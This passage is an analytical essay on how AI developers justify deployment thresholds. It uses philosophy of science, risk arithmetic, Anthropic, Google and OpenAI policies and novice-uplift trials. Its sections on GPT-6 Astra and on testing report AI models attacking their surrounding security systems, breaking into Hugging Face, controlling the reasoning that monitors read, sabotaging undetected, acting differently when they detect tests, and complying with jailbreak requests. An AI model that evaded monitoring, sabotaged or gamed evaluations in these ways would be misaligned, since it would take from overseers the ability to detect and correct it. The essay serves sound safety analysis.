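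Still, the reply leads back to the regress that R1 was supposed to stop. To find out whether following the evidence serves her ends, a person has to look at the evidence and let it change her mind, so she must already treat evidence as a reason for belief. Siegel therefore seems right that at least one norm is not purely instrumental, and Laudan's claim that all rules of method are hypothetical is too strong. Like doubts about R1, this concession matters less to people arguing about the evidence for a particular rule, such as the one about blinding.

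### Standards that define what counts as evidence

In March 1990, the journal of the Philosophy of Science Association published a symposium on normative naturalism, with papers by Laudan, Doppelt and two other philosophers. Doppelt argued that some rules of method are foundational standards, which define what a scientific community counts as evidence, proof, explanation or knowledge. Scientists defend or challenge such standards by asking how well they fit with the rest of their scientific judgements. Doppelt thinks this describes scientists' actual debates better than Laudan's picture, in which they compare the success of rival rules.

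Suppose two groups of testers disagree about how to find out whether a system can help novices make a pathogen. The first asks experts to rate the system's written instructions. The second tests whether novices can complete a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty with the system's help. Someone proposes to test which method is more accurate by checking whether the experts' ratings predict the novices' laboratory results. But this comparison uses laboratory success as the correct answer, which is the second group's standard. The first group might object that a few nervous volunteers in an unfamiliar laboratory show very little about what a determined person could do.

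Researchers testing the rule about blinding could avoid this difficulty by using an inert pill, because they knew in advance that the right answer was "no effect". If people have a case like this, with a known answer, they can test a standard in Laudan's way; otherwise they have to argue as Doppelt describes, by asking which standard makes better sense of everything else they accept. Doppelt's objection limits where Laudan's method can be used, but does not show that it fails for ordinary rules.

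In his symposium paper, Laudan joked that there would be no fun in being a naturalist without a licence to commit the naturalistic fallacy, meaning the step from "is" to "ought". Freedman defends him more seriously, pointing out that "natural" can mean empirical, as opposed to supernatural, or factual, as opposed to evaluative. Laudan is committed only to being empirical, so he can study norms as long as he does so by observation. For instance, he can find out which norms scientists follow and adopt those.

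Freedman accepts that defending naturalism this way leads to a kind of relativism, because observation may turn up many different norms and a naturalist has no standard outside scientific practice for choosing among them. She doesn't think this makes science irrational, but it is a large concession for someone who wanted evidence to establish what people ought to do.

Resnik proposed abandoning the distinction between hypothetical and other imperatives because he thought it did not help people understand the rules of science. The wide reading of the instrumental principle gives him some support. On that reading, the principle applies to everyone, whatever their ends, which is how Kant described categorical imperatives. So if Laudan's hypothetical rules depend on this principle, they depend on something that looks categorical.

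Philippa Foot noted that a club's rules apply to its members regardless of what they want, even though a member may have no reason to comply. A law that sets a threshold for AI systems would likewise apply to a company that does not care about biological attacks. The law serves somebody else's end, as does the demand that a drug company blind its trials, and evidence that the law fails to serve that end would count against keeping it. We can test whether the law serves that end without deciding whether to call the law hypothetical. Resnik's objection is therefore a problem for how Laudan classifies rules, but not for how he tests them.

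### Do we need the rules at all?

The philosopher Jonathan Knowles objects that scientists would have no use for hypothetical imperatives, and he doubts that such conditionals are rules at all. The objection is understandable. If a researcher wants to measure a drug's own effect and knows that only blinding will let her do it, telling her that she ought to blind the trial gives her no further information.

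Knowles also thinks the distinction between cognitive means and ends is poorly founded. Avoiding ad hoc hypotheses, for example, might be a way to get good theories, or it might be part of what makes a theory good, in which case there is no separate result to measure.

*Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* discusses a related worry, that instrumental norms are trivial. It compares them to the commands of a king in a story by Antoine de Saint-Exupéry. The king orders people to do only what they were already going to do, so nobody disobeys him, but he has no real authority.

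Instrumental norms are not quite that empty, because people do fail to take means they know to be necessary, through distraction, depression, rage or grief. A rule can also help someone who expects to be tempted. A developer may be glad it set a limit in advance when a rival is about to release a similar system and everyone in the company wants to hurry.

The comparison with the king fits better when people can change their ends. Suppose a developer wants to keep the added chance of a biological attack below 1 in 100,000 a year, and makes a rule against releasing any system with an estimate above that. The estimate for its next system is 3 in 100,000. The developer can hold the system back, or it can decide that a limit of 5 in 100,000 is good enough and release it. Either way, its actions fit its ends, so it has not violated the instrumental principle. Anyone who thinks the developer should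 have kept the original limit needs a reason for keeping that end, and proof that the original rule worked would not provide one.

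## What does a deployment threshold claim when it is written out in full?

Suppose a company adopts the rule "Do not release a system that gives novices clear instructions for making a pathogen." Like Popper's rule about ad hoc hypotheses, this rule does not state its purpose. It also leaves out a good deal of reasoning about attackers, weapons and deaths, and nobody can check that reasoning until it is written out.

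### From a capability to an acceptable risk

A developer can supply the reasoning with a risk model, which describes how a capability could lead to harm. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a terrorist group steals an AI system, uses it to plan a biological weapon, then develops and releases the weapon, killing people. With a risk model, a developer can translate a limit on risk into a limit on capability, much as American nuclear regulators use limits on risk to decide which safety measures to require of power plants.

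With invented figures, the company's full argument might run as follows:

1. **Definition:** A system "gives novices clear instructions" if at least half of them can use it to complete a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty.
2. **Fact:** With this system's help, 60% of novices complete the task.
3. **Fact:** If the company releases the system, 50 groups will use it over the next year to attempt a biological attack, and it will raise each group's chance of success by 1 in a million.
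4. **Fact:** A successful attack would kill about a million people.
5. **Definition:** "Harm" means deaths anywhere in the world, within a year of the release, that would not have happened without the system.
6. **Value premise:** Nobody ought to add more than 1 in 100,000 a year to the chance of harm on this scale.
7. **Conclusion:** The company ought not to release the system as it stands.

Fifty chances of 1 in a million come to 5 in 100,000, which is five times the limit, so the conclusion follows.

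Evidence cannot refute the definitions, but the choice of definitions can change the verdict. If the company had counted instructions as clear only when 90% of novices succeeded, the same system would have fallen below the line. The company might have a good reason to prefer 50%, such as that it would rather stop too many systems than too few. That preference is a value judgment, even though the definition it supports looks like a technical specification.

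The argument also turns a limit on risk into a limit on capability. If 50 groups are trying to carry out an attack, the added chance of one stays within 1 in 100,000 only if the system raises each group's chance by no more than 1 in 5 million. If the number of groups doubles, the limit for each group falls to 1 in 10 million, even though nobody's values have changed. A company that keeps its old capability threshold has then accepted twice as much risk, perhaps without noticing.

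Writing the arguments out also makes it possible to compare thresholds. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may set one capability threshold at a much higher level of risk than another if they never translate both into the same units. A company might tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance that a cyberattack kills a thousand people, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that a biological attack does. Unless it has a reason to treat the two differently, it could prevent more deaths by moving some of its effort from biology to cybersecurity.

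### What the limit covers

"No more than 1 in 100,000" means very little until somebody specifies which harms count. The company in the example counts only deaths. It could also have set limits for injuries or economic damage, and many regulators set separate limits for the risk to any one person and the risk that a single event kills a large group. The company could instead have limited an earlier step, the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon. That chance would be easier to estimate than the chance of deaths. But Koessler and colleagues point out that it is harder to say how much of it is acceptable, since we would first need to judge how often people who acquire such weapons kill with them.

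The limit also needs a time period. An added chance of 1 in 100,000 every year comes to about 1 in 10,000 over ten years. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues think twelve months might suit AI companies, which plan by the year, but a group may need several years to develop a biological weapon. If a release in 2026 enables an attack in 2029, the attack falls outside a twelve-month limit, and the company can meet that limit without doing anything to prevent the attack.

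Choosing the territory a threshold covers raises a similar difficulty. The US nuclear regulator considers people within a mile of the plant for one of its limits and people within fifty miles for another. An AI company sells its services around the world, and a cyberattack can reach any computer connected to the internet, so it is hard to justify a threshold that covers anything less than the whole world.

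A threshold also depends on what counts as causing a harm. Lawyers often ask whether a harm would have happened but for a certain act, and the company's definition of harm uses this test. On its own, the test can include very indirect effects. If a man loses his job to an AI system, starts drinking and dies, the system may count as a cause of his death. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that a limit could cover only direct effects, including what malicious users do with a system but not what happens to workers it displaces. They admit that the line is blurry. They also see a danger in letting each company treat the systems it expects its competitors to release as part of the background risk. All the companies could then act recklessly, each describing its own contribution as small because it expects the others to be reckless.

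A limit's meaning also depends on how many scenarios it covers. For rocket launches, the US Federal Aviation Administration used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from explosive debris, toxic gases and the blast wave. In 2016 it replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three dangers together, to simplify licensing. Koessler and colleagues describe the overall limit as about the same, since the three old limits add up to 90 in a million and the new one is 100 in a million.

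However, the change can matter a lot for a particular launch. A rocket with a risk of 80 in a million from debris and 5 in a million from each of the other two dangers fails the old rule, because 80 is more than 30, but passes the new one, because the total is 90. Any rocket that meets all three old limits also meets the combined one. Engineers can measure how large each danger is, but a regulator who lets a launch use its whole allowance on debris also has to judge that it doesn't matter which of the three dangers people face, and people who live under the flight path might disagree.

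An AI developer also has to choose whether a risk limit applies to each scenario or to all of them combined. If it sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for each of ten different scenarios, it may be accepting a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year.

### The simplest rule

The company's argument includes no justification for the limit of 1 in 100,000. The company could try to derive the limit by comparing the harm a release might do with the good it would do.

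Let B be the number of deaths that releasing the system would prevent in a year, for example by helping researchers to develop medicines. Let L be the number of deaths in a disaster, and p the chance that the release leads to one in that year. The release then causes pL expected deaths. If the company wants as few deaths as possible on average, it should prefer releasing the system to withholding it whenever

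pL < B.

Dividing both sides by L gives

p < B/L,

so the threshold, which we can call p*, is B/L.

Suppose the system would prevent 200 deaths a year, and a disaster would kill 1,000,000 people. Then p* is 200 divided by 1,000,000, or 20 in 100,000 a year. The company's analysts estimated the risk at 5 in 100,000, a quarter of p*. At that risk, the release would cause an average of 50 deaths a year and prevent 200, so the system passes.

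This is the same system that failed before. The company has only replaced a fixed limit on risk with a rule that weighs risk against benefit. Nobody has revised any estimate of what the system can do, who would misuse it or how many people would die.

The new threshold also depends on the size of the benefit. If the system would prevent only 40 deaths a year, p* falls to 4 in 100,000 and the system no longer meets it. If it would prevent none, p* is zero and the company may not add any risk. This makes it awkward to fix the threshold in advance, as companies and regulators want to do. A company that calculates p* once, for a system that prevents 200 deaths, and then applies it to every later system might release one that prevents 20 deaths and carries a risk of 1 in 10,000. That release would cause 100 expected deaths, five times as many as it prevents.

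Benefits are also difficult to measure. Shipping regulators have set a target for how much benefit should accompany each expected death. They took the ratio from aviation, which has a good safety record, and measured the benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific discoveries.

Even with perfect estimates of B, L and p, anyone who uses the rule to decide about a release relies on a number of value premises:

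- Only deaths matter. Injuries, lost savings, political freedom and scientific knowledge count for nothing, except where they affect the number of deaths.
- Every death counts equally, whether the person is nine or ninety.
- A death that the release causes is no worse than a death that it would have prevented.
- A million deaths in one disaster are exactly a million times as bad as one death. Giving disasters more weight than this would lower the threshold.
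- It doesn't matter whether the people at risk are the people who benefit, or whether anybody asked them.
- Deaths after the end of the year don't count.
- The right baseline is a world in which the company withholds this system and everything else goes on as before.
- The company may act on its best estimate of p, without a margin for error.
- The company ought to maximise expected net benefit, which means choosing the option that does best on average across everything that might happen.

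Someone could accept all the other claims and still reject the demand to maximise expected net benefit, without being mistaken about the facts. She might think that nobody should take more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people, however many lives it would save on average. She could point out that averages are a good guide for an insurer, who takes thousands of similar risks and can expect the losses to even out, but a disaster on this scale may leave no chance to make up the loss. A defender of the rule, who need not be mistaken about the facts either, would reply that the deaths of the 200 people who die each year without the new medicines matter just as much.

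The rule also has a weakness by its own standards. Laudan insisted that the evidence for a rule has to compare it with the alternatives, and the test pL < B compares releasing the system only with withholding it. The company might have a third option, such as filtering the system's answers. Suppose the filters cut the risk to 1 in 100,000 and also get in the way of some medical research:

| Option | Deaths prevented | Added chance of disaster | Expected deaths caused | Net deaths prevented |
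|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release without filters | 200 | 5 in 100,000 | 50 | 150 |
| Release with filters | 190 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 180 |

Both kinds of release pass the test, but a company that wants to maximise expected net benefit has to add the filters, because they save thirty more lives on average. A threshold that only separates acceptable from unacceptable releases doesn't distinguish between the two, so it makes sense for companies to attach both safeguards and prohibitions to their thresholds.

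### Benefits and costs at Anthropic and Google

Among the large developers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the stated goal closest to the one in this rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, describes the company's aim as ensuring that the benefits of its models exceed their costs from the perspective of the world at large. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems.

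Anthropic lists four thresholds. A system crosses one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses another if it can replace the few hundred specialists whose help a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind. The other two concern systems that are in a position to carry out serious sabotage and systems that can automate the work of large research teams.

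Crossing a threshold does not by itself rule out deployment. For the lower of the two weapons thresholds, Anthropic commits to keeping protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include automatic filters, access restrictions and a programme of trying to break its own safeguards. It also recommends that every developer whose models reach this threshold make "a strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic does not commit to following its recommendations for the industry if competitors ignore them. It has dropped an earlier commitment to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what others did.

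Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report explaining whether and why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' systems would impose much of the risk anyway, Anthropic's board and a separate trust must also approve it. Anthropic has therefore considered the baseline for measuring risk, and it promises to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant even if its marginal risk is small.

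The missing premise is how much benefit would justify a given chance of catastrophe. Anthropic also does not state which benefits count or put a number on "significantly more likely". Suppose the company reports that a model adds 5 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and will speed up cancer research by several months. A reader who accepts both estimates still can't work out from the policy whether Anthropic should release the model.

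The same research laboratory, with the same output, could have been over Anthropic's threshold for automated research on one reading and under it on another. In February 2026 the policy described AI that could compress two years of progress into one. As Anthropic (2026) later explained, readers could take this to mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. These differ because doubling the number of researchers, say, need not double the rate of discovery. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning. In July it added that a steady rate of progress would not count as a dramatic acceleration, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. It wanted to detect progress that feeds on itself and speeds up.

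Google stated a similar goal in 2018, promising that where there was a material risk of harm, it would go ahead only if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues quote this principle and call it a risk threshold, but a very vague one. We can make "substantially" a number k in the simple rule, so that the benefits must be at least k times the expected harm and the threshold becomes B/(kL). With the figures above, the company's system passes if k is 2, which gives a threshold of 1 in 10,000, but fails if k is 10, which gives 2 in 100,000. Measuring the system could not show which value of k Google meant.

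Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Like Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier policies, it set capability thresholds and called for further safety measures before a model crossed them. Koessler and colleagues found at the time that companies setting such thresholds seemed mostly to ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. A threshold set without considering likelihood lacks two premises, an estimate of the risk and a limit to compare it with. It can be too strict as well as too lax, because a capability that sounds alarming may add little danger if the people who would misuse it can't get access to it.

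### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more specific about the harm it is meant to prevent. A harm counts as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. It concentrates on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI.

OpenAI chose these areas by five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, and the company must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm itself must be severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A danger that nobody knows how to test for does not qualify, however serious it may be, though OpenAI may still research it. A harm that builds up slowly and that people could still remedy does not qualify either.

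OpenAI defines a "High" and a "Critical" level for each area. A system reaches High in biology, for example, if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. Because the baseline year is fixed, OpenAI can't make a new model look harmless by comparing it with last year's. In cybersecurity, a system reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

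OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development. In the 2025 framework, the company had not yet determined which safeguards would suffice at Critical, and it committed to halt further development until it had.

So OpenAI states how bad the harm would have to be, but not how small a chance of it would be acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an online forum, makes the related complaint that the framework isn't much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance for the safeguards.

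The simple rule can fill the gap. If a system would prevent 200 deaths a year and the disaster would kill 2,000 people, a toll within OpenAI's definition of severe harm, then p* is 200 divided by 2,000, or 1 in 10. Hardly anyone would want a company to take a one-in-ten chance each year of killing 2,000 people, even if it saved 200 others. People who find this limit absurd must reject at least one of the value premises behind it, most likely the premise that causing a death is no worse than failing to prevent one, or the premise that it doesn't matter who bears the risk.

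### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has had to apply its Critical level to a real system. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra, its then-unreleased model. Shortly before, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

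According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), these two developments led the company to pause part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and keep its largest planned training run on hold. Some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter controls. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the revision was already under way.

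On 1 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level, using the same two conditions as in the 2025 framework. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the underlying computer. OpenAI also concluded there that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and that it could therefore release the model.

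It did so two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. But OpenAI at first offered the most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems. Crossing the company's highest threshold therefore led to delays, stronger safeguards and restricted access, but not to a ban.

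This is consistent with the framework, which tied the halt to the lack of adequate safeguards and not to the capability alone. It is also a reasonable kind of rule, for the same reason that the filters in the earlier example were worth having. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also block legitimate work by mistake, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Somebody had to decide that the added protection was worth this loss.

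OpenAI's rule, written out as a hypothetical imperative, is roughly: "If you want to keep the risk of severe harm sufficiently small, do not release a model at the Critical level without safeguards like these." OpenAI published evidence for the factual part. When testers used tricks designed to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another set of tests, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

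These results support the claim that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to help an attacker or to go beyond what its users have authorised. They don't show whether the remaining risk is small enough. Astra still complied with 8.5% of the forbidden requests, and the other safeguards have to catch whatever gets through. Astra is also much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a single failure could do more damage.

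Some of the evidence weighed against release. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write down before they act, and it reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what this reasoning contained. When testers instructed Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage undetected, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI disclosed this and released the model anyway, so it must have judged the remaining risk acceptable. Neither of its September announcements gives a figure for that risk or for the maximum it would accept.

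## Which of those claims can testing decide?

A company with a rule like OpenAI's relies on three factual claims about each system: that it has a dangerous capability, that this capability raises the chance of harm, and that the safeguards bring the chance back down. Evidence bears on all three, but it is usually strongest on what the system can do and weakest on how many people will be harmed as a result.

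### Showing that a system has a capability

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published the results of an unusually hard test. It told several OpenAI models to take administrative control of the research section of Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute did not deliberately build an attack route into the network and gave the models no further instructions. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

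A single success would have shown that a model can do this at least sometimes. The failures are harder to interpret, because GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling even its results for the two successful models "a floor, not a ceiling". Tests are therefore better at showing that a system has crossed a capability threshold than at showing that it hasn't, which is what a developer needs to show to release the system without extra safeguards.

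The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had turned off some of Windows's protections, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. More testing could settle much of this, since AISI could repair the router, add defenders and run the test again. But OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "hardened" targets, and somebody still has to decide how well defended a network must be to count as hardened.

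### A trial with 153 novices

A model that knows a lot about biology won't necessarily help a beginner do laboratory work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Researchers at a laboratory called Active Site then wanted to know whether people with almost no laboratory experience could turn such knowledge into results.

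Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, for the experiment described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly gave 77 of them language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used the models.

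Before the trial began, the researchers chose as their main measure the number of people who completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio between these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with the models either cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

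The interval is wide because very few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. They calculated afterwards that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A non-significant result from such a trial is weak evidence that the models made no difference.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence, since the two intervals describe different quantities.) They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the one they had committed to in advance. Still, the estimate fits with other signs of modest help.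 The people with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

If a company's threshold is making novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task, the trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 fell short of it. The trial does not settle whether those models doubled novices' chances of success, and it does not support the claim that they gave no help at all.

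The company in the earlier example counted instructions as clear if at least half of novices could complete a harmless laboratory task with the system's help. If the task is growing cells, the models of mid-2025 were already over that threshold, but more than half of the people who used the internet without language models succeeded too. If the task is the three-part sequence, the models were far below the threshold. Test results can show whether a system has crossed it only after the company chooses the task and specifies whether it means the success rate with the system's help or how much the system changes that rate.

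The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. They were novices, so their results are weak evidence of how much a trained biologist would gain. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

### Newer models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and some later evidence suggests that newer ones would help more. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for a task that begins with planning on a computer and ends with work by hand. Of the 60 people with language models who requested materials, only 29 used a plan that could have worked, whereas the original analysis had suggested that nearly everybody got the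 plan right and then failed at the bench. Twelve of those 29 succeeded. Many of the others had followed bad advice from a model, including mistakes that the models of 2026 no longer make.

If all 60 had received good advice and the same proportion had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory. But it still weakens the argument that a lack of practical skill will protect us however good the models become.

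Models already help much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares this result with the laboratory trial and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

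As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, though researchers have run randomised trials on other subjects. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot comparing how well two of Anthropic's models helped people make a piece of AI training software run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Biology may be different, but a developer shouldn't assume that a result from 2025 holds for the system it plans to release now.

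### From help in a laboratory to harm

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure success at laboratory tasks, not deaths. No ethical experiment can measure every step from laboratory success to deaths, so analysts have to build a risk model.

Some of them ask forecasters to estimate how much greater skill would increase the risk of harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey in which respondents thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future version of the Active Site trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. So they did not expect harm to rise in proportion to skill. Their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the real trial's results and each other's forecasts. Evidence can therefore reduce disagreement about risk, though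 people who agree may still be wrong. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 12% without language models and 27% with them, both well above what Hong and colleagues found.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends a more systematic method for assessing the risk of cyberattacks, called a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes. Analysts can take some of these probabilities from tests of AI systems and others from past incidents or expert judgement. When new evidence changes one probability, analysts can recalculate the rest. The white paper applies the method to phishing, in which criminals use fake messages to trick people into giving away passwords or money.

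In an invented example, 20% of the phishing messages written with a new AI system get past an organisation's filters, and 10% of the people who receive one give away a password, so 2% of the messages succeed. If a later experiment shows that only 6% of recipients give away a password, the estimate falls to 1.2%. Anyone who disagrees with this change can dispute the 6% figure, since the rest of the calculation is the same.

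But multiplying two averages assumes that they are unrelated. Suppose half of all organisations are careful and half are careless:

| Organisation | Messages that pass the filters | Recipients who are fooled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Careless | 35% | 18% | 6.3% |
| Average | 20% | 10% | 3.2% |

The averages in the middle columns are the same as before, but the true success rate is 3.2%, not 2%, because the organisations with weak filters also have the most gullible staff. A network that includes the organisation's carefulness as a common cause gives the correct rate. If the analysts never thought of carefulness, their estimate will be too low, and measuring the two averages more precisely will not correct it.

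Analysts may also leave out whole routes to harm, or their diagram of those routes may go out of date. In early 2025 a criminal with little technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month, while closely directing its work. By November, Anthropic had reported a spying campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. Analysts who had assumed that a person must direct each step would have had to redraw their diagram as well as change the numbers in it. They can test parts of a risk model by comparing its predictions with the incidents that follow, but they have no incidents to compare for catastrophes that have never happened.

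### Whether the safeguards work

AISI switched off the OpenAI models' safeguards before testing them on Zero Energy, and the models in the biology trial had no filters either. Both choices make sense for measuring capability, but the results don't measure how much the safeguards reduce the danger. To measure that, testers need to try the same attack with and without the safeguards.

Developers can learn a lot from such tests. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's account of testing two models it released in November 2026. OpenAI found that the models had become less resistant to tricks for getting forbidden help, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they would refuse.

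A refusal rate doesn't directly measure a reduction in risk, however, because a person can keep trying. In OpenAI's earlier tests of Astra, 8.5% of forbidden requests got through. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance, a person who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, unless another safeguard stopped her.

People may also get around a safeguard without breaking it. Some developers publish only part of the information about their biological AI tools, partly to keep the tools from people who would misuse them. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can re-create such a tool from what its developers have published. If they can, restricting access to the original will prevent less misuse than its developers hope.

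### Rare failures

If a failure could kill thousands of people, even a small failure rate may be too high. Suppose a system fails dangerously with probability p each time testers try it, and that the tries are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the next. The chance of n tries without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Testers can ask which value of p would bring this chance down to 5%:

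(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, testers would see a clean record less than 5% of the time. After 300 tests without a failure the bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. A single failure raises it to roughly 4.7/n. (Testers choose the figure of 95%, and a stricter one would require more tests.)

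Testing is practical for moderate limits. A developer can quickly run 3,000 automated tests and, if none fails, have good evidence that a filter fails less than once in 1,000 tries. But if a regulator allows only one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, the developer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years.

An aircraft manufacturer could never do that, but an AI developer can copy its system. A million copies running at once would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. Could the developer meet the limit this way?

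Tests on copies of a system aren't independent, because the copies share the same training and flaws. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests by writing 100 scenarios and rewording each one 100 times. If the system handles every version of a scenario the same way, the developer has effectively run only 100 tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3%, not the 0.03% the developer would get by counting all 10,000.

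The tests must also resemble the situations the system will face, and there are good reasons to doubt that AI tests do. Attackers don't choose their requests at random. If one wording in 100,000 defeats a filter, a random sample will probably miss it, but anyone who finds that wording can use it repeatedly and share it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that an advanced system's capabilities also depend on the context, the prompt, the tools connected to it and the other software it works with. A system that passes its tests in one setting may therefore fail in another.

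A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of distinguishing tests from ordinary use than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model misbehaves less when it detects a test, running more tests of the same kind will only measure more precisely how it behaves in tests.

Developers can reduce the number of tests they need by using several safeguards. Suppose a request has to get past two filters, and 30,000 tests of each, with no failures, show that it fails less than once in 10,000 tries. If the filters fail independently, both will fail together less than once in 100 million tries, and the developer needs only 60,000 tests instead of an impossible 300 million. But the same disguise might get a request past both filters, so the developer also needs evidence that they fail independently.

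### GPT-6.1 Astra

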